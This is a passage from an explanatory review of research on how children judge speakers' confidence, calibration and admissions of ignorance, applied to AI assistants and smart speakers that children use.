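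Switching which woman sounded confident made little difference. Children sided with whoever sounded sure at the moment on an average of 3.75 of 5 trials in the consistent condition and 3.55 in the inconsistent one, a difference well within chance. On the first trial after the switch, 81% already chose the newly confident woman's answer.

A third experiment removed all cues to the women's current confidence. Forty-one children of the same ages saw the confident and hesitant women, and the experimenter then read out, in a neutral voice, names that the women had supposedly written down. Children sided with the previously confident woman on an average of 2.51 of 5 trials, almost exactly chance. The 28 who correctly remembered how each woman had behaved averaged 2.79, also not reliably above chance. The children also didn't think that she knew more about bugs or planets. More of them wanted to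 play with her (25 of 37), but with six questions, one such result could easily occur by chance.

Juteau and colleagues conclude that four- and five-year-olds mainly treat confidence as information about the current answer, though the researchers can't rule out a small lasting effect. Their experiment with two- and three-year-olds was largely inconclusive because these children showed no overall preference for the confident woman, even when her manner stayed the same. Many seem to have just repeated the last word they heard.

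This is mostly good news for an assistant whose tone changes from answer to answer. Juteau and colleagues say that parents and teachers needn't worry that an honest "I'm not sure" will make children distrust them, and the same may be true for a machine. If the assistant hedges about Saturn, a five-year-old will probably still believe its confident answer about Jupiter.

But if preschoolers judge each "I'm sure" separately, an assistant that sounds sure about everything loses no credibility with them until they catch it in a mistake. And because the children couldn't see the pictures, the experiments don't show how they would treat a speaker who had been confidently wrong and then changed her tone.

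Older children are more likely than younger ones to read a chatbot's answers, and its earlier answers may have more influence on how they judge later ones. Fobert's schoolchildren made this kind of inference when they expected the confident woman to have written the right names. Months of using the same assistant could also affect a child more than a few minutes of watching strangers on video.

### Mistakes the child can't see

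The children who stopped trusting a confident speaker could all tell that the speaker was wrong. They already knew what a spoon was and where whales live, or they watched a block fail to start a machine. But a child usually asks an assistant about something she doesn't know. If the answer is wrong, nothing in the conversation shows it, so she can't take the mistake into account when deciding whether to trust the assistant again.

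Children who had no useful information about the speakers' past accuracy are therefore the better guide to what such a child will do. In Brosseau-Liard and colleagues' study, children who had no history phase favoured the confident woman. The children in Juteau and colleagues' study did too; they couldn't see the pictures. Neither group could check what the speakers said, so they had only confidence to go on. All the speakers were people, though, and children may judge machines differently, including robots that make mistakes.

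An assistant probably seems more accurate to a child than it is, because the child catches only some of its mistakes. Suppose a nine-year-old asks an assistant 30 questions in a week and it gets three wrong, and she already knew the answers to five of the 30. If the mistakes fell at random, she would catch about one every two weeks. She would probably catch fewer, since a model is less likely to be wrong about things a nine-year-old knows than about obscure ones.

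A child may learn that an answer was wrong only later, for instance when a teacher marks the homework. Luchkina, Corriveau and Sobel (2020), in *I Don't Believe What You Said Before*, found that preschoolers discount what a speaker told them earlier once they learn that the speaker is inaccurate. So a late correction can still help. But the child has to trace the mistake back to the assistant, and by then she may not remember whether the answer came from a chatbot, a book or a friend.

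Gelpí and colleagues cite work by Vanderbilt and colleagues (2014) in which young children still accepted what an inaccurate speaker said when they had no other source, so catching a mistake may not be enough to make a child doubt the speaker. They also cite a more hopeful result from Orticio and colleagues (2024), in which children aged four to seven who had come across errors they could detect later checked more before accepting new claims.

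That suggests parents and teachers could have a child quiz the assistant on a subject she knows well, such as her own school or a favourite game, and look for mistakes. This could backfire if a good model gets everything right, because the child will then have a perfect track record to remember when she asks about something she can't check.

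## Whether children give credit for a well-placed hedge

If a speaker hedges mostly on the answers she gets wrong, a listener can rely on her when she sounds sure. Adults think better of a speaker who does this. Children start to think less of people for unjustified confidence at about four or five. But in the main experiments on justified hesitancy, even seven- and eight-year-olds gave a speaker no credit for it. All of these experiments used human speakers or cartoon people. If children treat assistants the same way, an assistant that hedges honestly may protect a child from a wrong answer without earning any extra trust.

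The whale experiment can't show whether children give credit for a well-placed hedge, because the confident woman was always wrong and the hesitant woman always right. Birch and colleagues point out that both women were therefore badly calibrated, and a child could choose between them on accuracy alone. A test of calibration needs two speakers who are wrong equally often, only one of whom hedges when she is wrong.

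### Two witnesses to a broken window

In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (2011), Tenney, Small and colleagues told adults and five- and six-year-olds a story in which someone hit a ball through a window. One witness said she knew that it was sunny, that the ball was red and that Tyler had hit it. The other said she knew that it was sunny and that Kenny had hit the ball, but thought "maybe" the ball was blue. At this point, both adults and children tended to believe the witness who was sure of everything.

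The researchers then revealed that it had been sunny but the ball was white. Both witnesses had been right about the weather and wrong about the ball, but only one had sounded sure about the ball. When the researchers asked again who had broken the window, adults now favoured the witness who had hedged, while children still favoured the one who had been sure throughout. A follow-up in which children learned new words gave the same result. The children used confidence and accuracy as separate cues but missed the relationship between them.

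In another experiment, adults who had to do a second task while judging the witnesses behaved like the children and preferred whoever had sounded most confident overall. Tenney and colleagues suggest that children may fail because using calibration is mentally demanding. A listener has to remember what each witness said and how sure she sounded, and then connect that with what turned out to be false. If this explanation is right, a teenager who understands calibration might still ignore it when using a chatbot while a video plays in the background.

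Adults who are paying attention care a lot about calibration, or how well a person's confidence matches the facts. In both experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), a mistake hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. In *The benefits of knowing what you know* (2008), MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained which of two witnesses to a car accident people believed. They argue that adults assume confidence is a good sign until they get evidence about a particular person's calibration. Five- and six-year-olds seem to start from the same assumption but have more trouble giving it up.

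### Looking inside the box

Birch and colleagues made calibration easier to see. Their first experiment, with 502 children aged 3 to 12, used the four covered boxes. One woman was confident about the boxes and the other was hesitant, and either both women had looked inside or neither had. They had good reason to be confident only if they had looked, and otherwise hesitation was justified. Afterwards both women sounded confident about some unusual animals, and each child made eight choices about whom to believe or ask. The table shows how often children chose the woman who had been confident about the boxes.

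| Age | Both women had looked | Neither had looked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 53% | 51% |
| 5 to 6 | 57% | 48% |
| 7 to 12 | 55% | 51% |

These effects are small. The largest difference, among five- and six-year-olds, was 57% against 48%, or about 9 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant at that age but not among three- and four-year-olds. In the oldest group, it was significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The effect showed no sign of growing steadily with age.

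Which woman played the confident part was irrelevant, but it affected children's choices more than whether the women had looked inside the boxes. Children preferred a woman called Andrea, whose odds of being chosen were about 1.3 times as high when she was the confident one. Whether the women had looked changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2.

Children's opinions of the women were clearer than their choices. About 72% of children said the confident woman was smarter when both women had looked, compared with about 54% when neither had. The two groups began to differ at around 4.8 years, and the gap widened with age as more children named the hesitant woman.

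But this experiment doesn't show that children valued the hesitant woman's caution. When neither woman had looked, children no longer preferred to learn from the confident one, but they split almost exactly evenly between the two rather than favoring the hesitant one. The researchers had told these children that both women's answers were wrong, because some children in a pilot decided that the confident woman "must have peeked inside before". Children who had lost faith in both women would also have split evenly.

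The next two experiments were designed to separate these possibilities. In one experiment, both women were confident but only one of them had looked. The 84 children, aged four to eight, chose on 58% of trials to learn from the woman who had looked, and 73% of the children said she was smarter. The 33 four-year-olds were above chance on both measures, though again only on one-sided tests. Age made no significant difference.

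In the other experiment, both women hesitated but only one had looked, so only the other had good reason to be unsure. The 76 children, aged five to eight, understood which woman had the better information. They accepted her answer more often during the box game, and this tendency grew with age. But when the women later spoke confidently about new animals, children showed no reliable preference for either. Their choices were within about three percentage points of an even split, and the seven- and eight-year-olds did no better than the younger ones. The children also didn't agree on which woman was smarter.

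Birch and colleagues conclude that children learn to be wary of unjustified confidence by about four, but don't understand justified hesitancy until some time after eight. They describe three stages. At first, children trust confident people and ignore hesitant ones. They then learn to avoid people who are confident without good reason, but still avoid everyone who hesitates. Later, they realise that a hesitant person may be worth listening to.

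The third stage rests on a finding that children showed no preference, and the researchers urge caution about it. Children could have excused the woman who looked into the box and still hesitated, because she might have seen something blurry. It is also possible that some children preferred the woman who had looked, because she had looked, while others preferred the woman who was right to hesitate, and the two preferences cancelled out.

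Huh and colleagues (2019), whose work Birch and colleagues describe, found a similar asymmetry in preschoolers. The children heard a confident speaker and a cautious one recommend different ice-cream shops. When both speakers were fully informed, the children trusted the confident one. When both had only partial information, the children didn't favor the confident speaker, but they didn't favor the cautious one either.

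### A confident mistake and a wrong guess

A stronger test of whether children value hedging is to let them discover that a speaker was wrong and see whether they are more forgiving if she had said she was guessing. Bridgers, Buchsbaum and colleagues (2015) ran this test with four-year-olds in the original version of the music-machine experiment (*Children's Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations*). As with the three-year-olds, the experimenter either claimed to know which block was better or said she was guessing, and later gave confident advice about two new blocks.

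The children noticed the hedge at first. When they had only the experimenter's word to go on, all 16 children who heard "I know" tried the block she recommended, compared with 11 of the 16 who heard her guess. The hedge also mattered when the evidence against her was weak. Other children saw the recommended block start the machine two times out of six and the other block two times out of three. Ten of the 19 who had heard her claim to know still thought the recommended block was better, compared with two of the 19 who had heard her guess.

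She then gave advice about new blocks, always claiming to know about them. Ten of the 19 children who had heard her make a confident mistake followed this advice, as did 11 of the 19 who had heard her make a mistake after saying she was guessing. Admitting that she was guessing therefore made almost no difference, and both groups trusted her less than children who hadn't seen her earlier advice fail.

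Perhaps the evidence was too weak for the children to be sure she had been wrong. Bridgers and colleagues note that a child might blame a flat battery or faulty wiring. So they ran a second experiment in which the recommended block failed all six times and the other worked all six times. All 32 children now said the other block was better. When the experimenter returned with new blocks, 11 of the 16 children who had seen her make a confident mistake trusted her, as did 11 of the 16 who had seen her guess wrong.

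The groups were small, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, both had the same result, and the second ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation.

Gelpí and colleagues extended this work in five experiments, three with adults and two with children. In the first, 296 adults did an online version of the same task, with a cartoon informant. When the evidence clearly showed she was wrong, adults were less likely to follow her later advice if she had been sure the first time. When the evidence was weaker, her earlier confidence made no clear difference, presumably because she might still have been right.

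The second experiment, with 277 adults, added an informant whose first claim proved correct. Adults trusted an informant's later advice much less after a confident mistake than after a confident claim that proved right. A wrong guess lowered their trust only slightly, and the drop fell just short of statistical significance. When the first claim was right, adults trusted the informant equally whether she had claimed to know or to be guessing.

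The third experiment tested 118 three-year-olds, most of whom went on believing a speaker who had been wrong. The last two experiments had participants compare two informants, as Bridgers and colleagues had suggested, because children might find this easier than judging one person alone. Both informants recommended the same block, one claiming to know and the other to be guessing, and both were wrong. They then confidently recommended different blocks from a new pair. Adults preferred the informant who had guessed, by odds of 2.35 to 1, or about 70% to 30%. When both informants had been confidently wrong, adults showed no clear preference.

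In the fifth experiment, 49 four-year-olds faced the same choice after watching videos of the two speakers. They split 55% to 45%, which is no different from chance. None of them still believed the first recommendation after seeing it fail, and if a child misremembered what the speakers had said about the new blocks, the experimenter corrected the mistake before the child chose. In a separate group with no evidence about accuracy, about 72% of children preferred a speaker who was sure to one who was guessing, so four-year-olds could tell the two apart.

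Each of the 49 children made only one choice, so the 55% is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 41% to 68%. The children are unlikely to have a preference as strong as the adults', but the experiment could have missed a weak one.

### What a wrong answer says about the speaker

Gelpí and colleagues' model of an ideal listener describes a speaker in terms of three things the listener can't see:

- **General knowledge:** whether she tends to know about this kind of thing. The listener starts out believing that she does with probability κ.
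- **Specific knowledge:** whether she knows the answer to this particular question. The probability is τ if she is generally knowledgeable and 1 − τ if she isn't.
- **Self-knowledge:** whether she can tell when she knows and when she doesn't. The listener starts out believing that she can with probability η.

A speaker who knows the answer gives the wrong one with probability ε. If she doesn't know it, she guesses and is right half the time. As before, a speaker with self-knowledge has a small chance δ of sounding sure when she doesn't know the answer, or unsure when she does. A speaker without self-knowledge sounds sure half the time.

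The listener then applies Bayes' rule, which increases belief in explanations that fit the evidence well and decreases belief in those that fit it badly. The following illustration uses the values that best fitted the adults in the first experiment (κ = 0.98, τ = 0.96, η = 0.80 and δ = 0.01) and the researchers' fixed value of ε = 0.01. It assumes that the listener knows the answer was wrong, whereas listeners in the full model must infer this from the machine.

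Before the speaker says anything, the probability that she knows the answer is 0.98 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.9416, which leaves 0.0584 that she doesn't. A wrong answer can come about in two ways:

- She knows the answer but makes a slip: 0.9416 × 0.01 = 0.0094.
- She doesn't know it and guesses wrong: 0.0584 × 0.5 = 0.0292.

Suppose she sounded sure. A speaker with self-knowledge would give a confident wrong answer with probability 0.0094 × 0.99 + 0.0292 × 0.01 = 0.0096. For a speaker without self-knowledge, the probability is (0.0094 + 0.0292) × 0.5 = 0.0193, about twice as high. Weighting these by the starting beliefs of 0.80 and 0.20 gives 0.0077 and 0.0039. The probability that she has self-knowledge therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.0077 / (0.0077 + 0.0039), or about 0.67.

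Now suppose she hedged. A speaker with self-knowledge would give a hedged wrong answer with probability 0.0094 × 0.01 + 0.0292 × 0.99 = 0.0290, while the probability for a speaker without it is still 0.0193. After the same weighting, belief in her self-knowledge rises from 0.80 to about 0.86. A wrong answer therefore makes the speaker look less self-aware if she was sure and more self-aware if she hedged.

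A listener whose model has no term for speakers' self-knowledge takes every "I know" nearly at face value. When a confident speaker is wrong, this listener assumes that she knew the answer and made a slip, so belief in her general knowledge stays at about 0.99. When a hedging speaker is wrong, the listener believes that she didn't know, and belief in her general knowledge falls to about 0.67, even though she was honest about guessing.

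The table also shows what happens after two mistakes of the same kind. This case is closer to the experiments, because the speaker said one block almost always worked and the other almost never did, and the demonstration contradicted both claims.

| What the listener believes | At the start | After one confident mistake | After one hedged mistake | After two confident mistakes | After two hedged mistakes |
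|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model: she has self-knowledge | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Full model: she is generally knowledgeable | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Full model: her next "I know" answer will be right | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| No self-knowledge term: she is generally knowledgeable | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| No self-knowledge term: her next "I know" answer will be right | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

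In the full model, hedging makes a speaker seem less knowledgeable, because someone who often has to guess can't know very much. But the hedging speaker's next "I know" deserves more trust than the other speaker's (0.87 against 0.73 after two mistakes), since she seems to say it only when it is true. After a single mistake the two are almost level, at 0.97 and 0.96, so even an ideal listener needs more than one example before calibration matters much.

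Without the self-knowledge term, the order reverses, and the speaker who was confidently wrong twice keeps slightly more trust than the one who guessed. Four-year-olds instead treated the two speakers about equally.

Gelpí and colleagues found much stronger evidence for the full model among adults than against it among children. For adults in the first experiment, the evidence favoured the full model over the version without self-knowledge by more than 100 million to one. The evidence from children favoured the version without self-knowledge, by about 26 to one for three-year-olds and about three to one for the four-year-olds tested by Bridgers and colleagues.

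The exception was the fifth experiment, where the version that learns nothing about the speaker fitted best, helped by a score that penalises extra complexity. The children's results are consistent with a listener who ignores calibration, but they don't show exactly what four-year-olds think about a speaker who has been wrong.

### Why the studies disagree about age

Birch and colleagues found some sensitivity to calibration in four-year-olds, while Tenney and colleagues found none in five- and six-year-olds. Differences between the tasks could explain the conflicting results.

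In the box experiments, children could see while a woman was speaking that her confidence was unjustified, because she hadn't looked. Three- and four-year-olds already understand that looking leads to knowing. In the window story, children learned the colour of the ball only afterwards, so they had to reconsider what each witness had said. Birch and colleagues think this extra step made the task harder. The box videos also showed four examples of each woman's behaviour, while the witnesses differed on only one statement.

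A child who catches an assistant in a mistake usually can't see what information the assistant had when it answered. If the correction comes later, the child also has to remember how sure the answer sounded and where it came from. Children therefore probably start giving assistants credit for a well-placed hedge at a later age than the box experiments suggest.

Bridgers and colleagues thought that using two speakers might make the contrast clearer, but when Gelpí and colleagues did so, four-year-olds still performed at chance. Two speakers also give a child more to remember.

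Part of the disagreement over whether four-year-olds use calibration may only be apparent, since both findings could reflect the same weak tendency to use it. Children in the box experiments preferred justified confidence only 58% of the time, and it took 84 children making eight choices each to detect that preference. An experiment with 49 children making one choice each can't rule out an effect that small.

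Forced choices add to the uncertainty because a child with no opinion still has to pick someone. *Children use the relative confidence of people with conflicting perspectives* describes a task that allowed answers in between. Ninety-two children aged five to ten heard two informants who sometimes disagreed about events the children hadn't seen, such as how many spots a monster had. By age eight, children who heard two equally confident reports settled on a compromise that neither informant had given, which a two-way choice would have hidden. An earlier report, *Children Leverage Confidence to Rationally Integrate Beliefs*, reports that when one informant was more confident, children of all ages chose that informant's answer.

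### Older children and the answer at hand

It isn't clear when children start to give credit for justified hesitancy, because the experiment that tested this most directly only included children up to age eight. The University of Montana's *UM Research Studies How Children Decide Who and What to Trust* (2026) describes newer research by Woodard, Severson and others, which found that both children and adults mistake poise for expertise, but that children start to become more discerning by age eight.

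Other studies suggest that children appreciate modesty a little earlier. Gelpí and colleagues cite work by Hagá and Olson (2017) and Bowes and colleagues (2025) in which children aged seven and over thought intellectually humble people were nicer, more knowledgeable and better to learn from. Younger children didn't consistently prefer them to arrogant people. However, a child who chooses a humble person over an arrogant one may just dislike arrogance. Birch and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their first experiment.

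Younger children may ignore calibration because they see confidence as information about the current answer rather than about the person, which is how Juteau and colleagues found that four- and five-year-olds mostly treat it. A child who thinks this way has no reason to connect someone's misplaced "I'm sure" yesterday with the same person's "I'm sure" today. Gelpí and colleagues also suggest that judging someone's self-knowledge may require a more advanced understanding of minds, because the child has to think about what other people believe about their own knowledge.

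A well-placed "I think" can make a child more willing to change their mind about an answer, even if it doesn't improve the child's opinion of the speaker. In the experiments by McLoughlin and colleagues, an uncertain claim that matched the evidence helped children reach the right conclusion about an unreliable cause. The four-year-olds in the block experiments were also quicker to abandon a guess than a confident claim when the evidence was mixed.

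This matters when developers ask children to compare assistants. If one version hedges on its doubtful answers and another sounds sure about everything, six-year-olds may well call the second one smarter, especially if they can't see its mistakes. Their ratings would measure how confident each assistant sounds, not how well calibrated it is. A developer who relied on those ratings could remove the hedges that children need.

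## How children take "I don't know"

A nine-year-old who reads a hedged answer such as "I think it's Saturn" can write down Saturn or look it up, but one who reads "I don't know" has to ask somebody else, try again or give up. Most children don't realize until they are between eight and ten that "I don't know" can be the better answer when nobody could know. But even four-year-olds will keep learning from a person who has admitted not knowing something.

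The meaning of "I don't know" depends on why there is no answer. It is reasonable not to know how many leaves are on all the world's trees, but plenty of people could say how many keys a piano has. A machine may also give this reply because it failed to process a question it could have answered, and children who use smart speakers have heard this often.

### Windows and leaves

In *The better part of not knowing*, Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2015) tested whether children recognise justified ignorance in people. The experimenter told children from kindergarten to sixth grade that they would play a detective game. She said she had asked people who called themselves experts a list of questions, and she suspected that some were better experts than others.

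Half of the 16 questions had answers someone could find, such as the number of windows on the White House. The other half asked for counts that were impossible to make, such as the number of leaves on a vast number of trees. For every question, one expert gave an exact number and the other said "I don't know because it is not possible to answer that question precisely." The child then chose which expert was better.

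When the number was knowable, people of all ages mostly chose the expert who gave it (90% of choices overall). The table shows how often they chose the expert who said "I don't know" when the number was unknowable.

| Group | Average age | Chose "I don't know" for unknowable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 5.6 | 28% |
| First grade | 6.5 | 27% |
| Second and third grade | 8.2 | 47% |
| Fourth to sixth grade | 10.5 | 74% |
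| Adults | 38.6 | 90% |

The two youngest groups preferred the impossible number. Kominsky and colleagues put the change in preference at about age nine, roughly between the ages of the two oldest groups of children. But choices varied widely within each group, so many children must make this change earlier or later.

The younger children may not have realised that nobody could count so many leaves. To check, Kominsky and colleagues ran a second experiment with 31 children aged five and six, 24 aged seven and eight, and 40 adults. Before choosing between experts, each person rated how hard it would be to find out a smaller version of the same fact. For instance, they rated how hard it would be to find out the number of blades of grass in Central Park, and later heard two experts on the number in all of New York State.

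Even the youngest children, aged five and six, rated the unknowable facts as harder than the knowable ones, with averages of 557 and 371 on a scale from 1 (easy) to 900 (hard). Yet they chose the expert who said "I don't know" for only 24% of the unknowable questions, compared with 43% among seven- and eight-year-olds and 83% among adults. How hard a person rated the questions didn't predict their choices once the researchers took age group into account.

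Kominsky and colleagues conclude that young children have the relevant knowledge but can't yet apply it when a speaker sounds sure. They suspect that children struggle to hold back their usual trust in a confident speaker. The ability to do so improves a lot between the ages of five and ten. Tenney and colleagues gave a similar explanation for children's trouble with calibration.

The ratings are also consistent with a simpler explanation. An average of 557 is not far above the middle of the scale, and a child can think a question is hard without thinking it is impossible to answer. A six-year-old might reasonably expect a good expert to be able to answer hard questions, and so be impressed by one who gives an exact number of blades of grass.

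The results for older children can also be read in more than one way. Birch and colleagues point out that a ten-year-old who picks the "I don't know" expert may not value the admission and may only be avoiding someone who makes an impossible claim. The forced choice can't separate these motives. Separating them would take two experts who both say "I don't know", one about the leaves and the other about the piano keys. A child who understands justified ignorance should think worse only of the expert who doesn't know about pianos. Birch and colleagues' own experiment with two hesitant women came close to this, but it included no children older than eight.

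A child's motive may not matter much when she is deciding whether to believe an assistant, since either one would stop her from copying down a ridiculous number. It matters more to a developer who hopes that an assistant's honest admissions of ignorance will make children trust its other answers, because a child who is only avoiding impossible claims has no reason to think better of an assistant that doesn't make them.

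The wording of the admission probably helped too, because the expert in these experiments gave a reason. Kominsky and colleagues expect that a bare "I don't know" would help a speaker much less, since people who know nothing about a subject also say it, but they didn't test this.

*The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (2026) gives some support to that expectation. It reports that children infer how much a speaker knows from how much information the speaker provides. Sentence length alone didn't explain this, because the researchers controlled for it with sentences that were redundant or true by definition. If children apply the same rule to machines, a bare "I don't know" will suggest to them that the machine knows very little, while "nobody can count that" gives them some information about the question.

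### The same choice between smart speakers

Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues, in *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?* (2025), replaced the human experts with smart speakers. They tested 124 American children aged 5 to 12 and 115 of their parents. Participants learned that a smart speaker searches the internet for answers and says them aloud. They then heard 12 questions, each answered by a new pair of speakers, and picked the better speaker for each.

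One speaker in each pair gave a definite answer, such as "There are exactly 88 keys on a piano." The other repeated the human expert's words, saying it didn't know because it wasn't possible to answer precisely. An automated female voice read both answers aloud as they appeared in speech bubbles, so the two speakers didn't differ in tone or manner as human speakers might.

There were four kinds of question, two of them unknowable:

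| Kind of question | Example | When children favoured "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowable future (4 questions) | The most popular boys' name three years from now | Mostly, from about age 8 |
| Unknowable number (4 questions) | Blades of grass that sprouted in New York State last year | Consistently, from about age 10 |
| Knowable present (2 questions) | The most popular household pet this year | Under 25% of the time |
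| Knowable number (2 questions) | Keys on a piano | Under 25% of the time |

The children's preference for "I don't know" increased with age only when the question had no knowable answer. This suggests that older children will still think less of an assistant that fails to answer an ordinary factual question, however politely it says it doesn't know.

Children accepted "I don't know" at a younger age for questions about the future than for questions about numbers, while their parents treated the two kinds of question alike. *The better part of not knowing* (2016), the longer version of Kominsky and colleagues' work, includes another experiment, which used predictions about the future. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues note that with human experts the order was reversed, and children accepted ignorance about huge numbers at a younger age than ignorance about the future.

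Girouard-Hallam and colleagues suggest that children see a smart speaker as partly like a person, so it can't see into the future, and partly like a computer, so it should be very good at counting. This would fit with other findings that some children think search engines know nearly everything.

They also consider the possibility that children under ten find large numbers harder to think about than the distant future. But this can't explain the reversal, because large numbers should be just as hard to think about when a person is answering.

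Still, the reversal comes from comparing separate studies, which tested different children years apart and asked some different questions. The definite answers may also not have been equally believable. The speaker that predicted the most popular boys' name said it would "definitely be Blaise", and an eight-year-old might reject that because she has never met a Blaise. She has no similar reason to doubt a fifteen-digit number of leaves. An experiment in which the same group of children heard people and machines answer the same questions would be much more convincing.

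Children who were familiar with smart speakers were more likely to accept exact answers to unknowable questions, particularly at the older ages. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues think these children may have used a smart speaker as a calculator or for homework and been impressed by it. That's plausible, but the study didn't record what the children used the devices for. Parents who buy smart speakers may also think more highly of technology and pass that opinion on to their children.

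Most of the families were middle or upper class, and the devices looked up answers online, whereas a chatbot composes them. The study also offered children only two options, an absurdly exact number or no number. A chatbot can say that nobody knows how many leaves there are and then give a rough estimate. Neither this study nor the one with human experts shows how a seven-year-old would judge such an answer.

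### What an admission of ignorance costs

Kushnir and Koenig (2017) tested whether four-year-olds stop believing a person altogether after she says she doesn't know something, a concern developers might also have about AI assistants. Some children saw an adult admit that she didn't know what to call common objects such as a ball, a book and a cup. Others saw an adult claim to know and get every name wrong, for example by calling the ball "a shoe".

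Kushnir and colleagues report that children who had seen the first adult were still willing to learn all sorts of things from her, including more words. The adult who was confidently wrong lost credibility, and children wouldn't trust her to tell them where a toy was hidden, even though they knew she could help them find it.

The adult who admitted ignorance didn't know the word "ball", which is much stranger than an assistant not being able to name a rare beetle, and she had no good reason not to know it. If four-year-olds forgive that, an occasional "I don't know" about a harder question seems unlikely to make them stop trusting an assistant.

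Several other studies seem to show the opposite. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues cite Sabbagh and Baldwin (2001) and Mills and colleagues (2011) as evidence that uncertainty and ignorance make children distrust a speaker. Mills and colleagues, like Corriveau, Meints and Harris (2009), found that children avoid asking an ignorant person when someone more knowledgeable is available. In these studies, children often treated ignorant people and mistaken people in much the same way. Three-year-olds in Koenig and Harris's study also preferred a speaker who knew to one who admitted ignorance.

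Differences in what the children had to choose between explain much of the conflict. A child with two informants can reasonably go to the one who knows more without thinking the other is useless. Kushnir and Koenig gave each group only one adult to judge and tested whether the children would believe her the next time she claimed to know something. They did, which fits Juteau and colleagues' finding that children this young mostly don't hold hesitation against a speaker's later answers.

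Kushnir and Koenig's experiment is the better guide to a child alone with a chatbot, while the experiments with two informants are more relevant to a child who has several sources, such as a chatbot, a search engine and an older sister. After an "I don't know", a child with several sources may well ask another one. That is a good outcome if the other source knows the answer, but not if it is a second chatbot that answers every question, including those nobody can answer.

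A child learns nothing right away from "I don't know," but a hedged guess may not teach a young child much more. Four-year-olds tend not to learn a word from an adult who sounds unsure of it, so "I think it's called a..." could have much the same effect at that age as "I don't know what it's called." An older child can at least take the guess and check it.

### Humble, arrogant and unsure people

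Related experiments on intellectual humility test what children think of people who recognise that they could be wrong. Hagá and Olson (2017) defined it as having the right amount of confidence in one's own beliefs and being willing to consider other people's. They asked children aged 4 to 11, and adults, to compare a humble person with either an arrogant one, who readily dismissed others' beliefs, or a diffident one, who was unsure of something she had good reason to believe.

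The youngest children didn't prefer the humble person to the arrogant or the diffident one. Older children and adults did, and they tended to think she was nicer than the arrogant person and smarter than the diffident one. Hagá and Olson conclude that people recognise humility as a virtue from middle childhood.

The diffident person is the more useful comparison for designers of assistants. Older children thought somebody who doubted a well-supported belief was less intelligent. An assistant that says "I'm not sure" about the number of keys on a piano might seem less intelligent to a ten-year-old too.

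Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *Do children value intellectual humility over intellectual arrogance?*, tested 229 children aged 4 to 11 in two studies. Children preferred a humble person to an arrogant one by about five and a half, and the preference grew stronger with age. It held both when the humble person seemed to be right and when it was unclear whether she was. Gelpí and colleagues give seven as the age for this kind of preference, but given these results, seven is better read as the age when it becomes dependable than as the age when it begins.

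Six-year-olds prefer a humble person to an arrogant one, yet they choose an expert who claims to have counted every leaf over one who says "I don't know." Two differences may explain this. The arrogant person was rude as well as overconfident, while the leaf experts didn't dismiss anybody. Also, the "I don't know" expert had no answer to offer, whereas a humble person can hold a belief with suitable caution, and children may see these quite differently.

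Children's response to uncertainty also depends on the subject. In a study of how children judge people facing moral dilemmas, *Seeing Gray in a World of Black and White* (Li and Kushnir, 2025), six- and seven-year-olds preferred a decision made with some uncertainty to one made with confidence, while eight-year-olds had no preference. So six-year-olds can see value in doubt about a hard moral choice, even though most children that age would still rather be given an exact number of leaves. The result for eight-year-olds suggests that appreciation of doubt may not rise steadily with age.

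### When a device fails to answer

Children have been hearing "I don't know" from machines for years, but rarely because a question was unanswerable. *Hey Google, Do Unicorns Exist?* (Lovato, Piper and Wartella, 2019) analysed what five- and six-year-olds in 18 families asked a Google smart speaker placed in their homes for about two weeks. The device transcribed 89% of the children's questions correctly but fully answered only half. In 22% of cases, it said it couldn't help.

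Most of those refusals had to do with the child's phrasing or missing context. One five-year-old asked "What the heck is that?", which would make sense only to somebody in the room. The device also failed to answer some good questions. A six-year-old who had just heard that squirrels don't particularly like pumpkins asked why they eat them, and the device replied "Sorry, I don't know how to help with that." It had particular trouble with "why" and "how" questions.

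A child who spends two weeks with such a device could reasonably conclude that "I don't know" means "ask me differently". In *Children asking questions* (2018), Yarosh, Thompson and colleagues looked at whether children can ask differently. They watched 87 children aged 5 to 12 and 27 adults use three prototype voice assistants, each with a hidden person working out its responses. The children had to get the answer to a question that the assistant would understand only if they reworded it or split it into parts.

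Children found it difficult to rephrase their questions. According to *Of Children and Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Yarosh's summary of the study, most children repeated the question more loudly or swapped a word for a synonym. They needed a few tries to find something that worked, and many of the younger ones couldn't do it without an adult's help.

Older children are more willing to move on when an assistant doesn't know the answer. Oranç and Ruggeri, in *Alexa, let me ask you something different* (2021), recorded 43 German-speaking children aged 3 to 10 as they talked to Amazon's Alexa at the Berlin Zoo. On average, 52% of the replies a child received were relevant and correct. In another 22%, Alexa said it didn't know. A further 17% were irrelevant, and 9% were so indirect that the child had to work out the answer.

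Oranç and Ruggeri found that after an unsatisfactory reply, older children were more likely than younger ones to ask a different type of question, for example about Alexa itself instead of a fact about the world. Older children were also more likely to change the topic once the analysis accounted for experience with voice assistants. The researchers suggest that these children had decided that "if Alexa doesn't know, she doesn't know". However, the study grouped all unsatisfactory replies together, so the children may have been reacting to irrelevant answers as much as to admissions of not knowing.

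Oranç and Ruggeri think that children may also give up more easily on questions about simple facts than on requests for an explanation. In earlier research, children who got a poor answer from an adult to a "why" or "how" question tended to repeat the question. Only 16 of the questions put to Alexa were requests for an explanation.

Some of Alexa's "I don't know" replies were justified because it had no access to facts that people around the child knew, a case the leaf questions don't cover. Younger children with little experience of voice assistants were more likely to ask about their own lives, such as "What is my sister's name?", and children who asked more of these questions got a larger share of "I don't know" replies. Alexa can't give the sister's name unless someone has supplied it. To judge that reply fairly, a child has to consider whether Alexa could have had the information, as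 well as whether anyone could know the answer.

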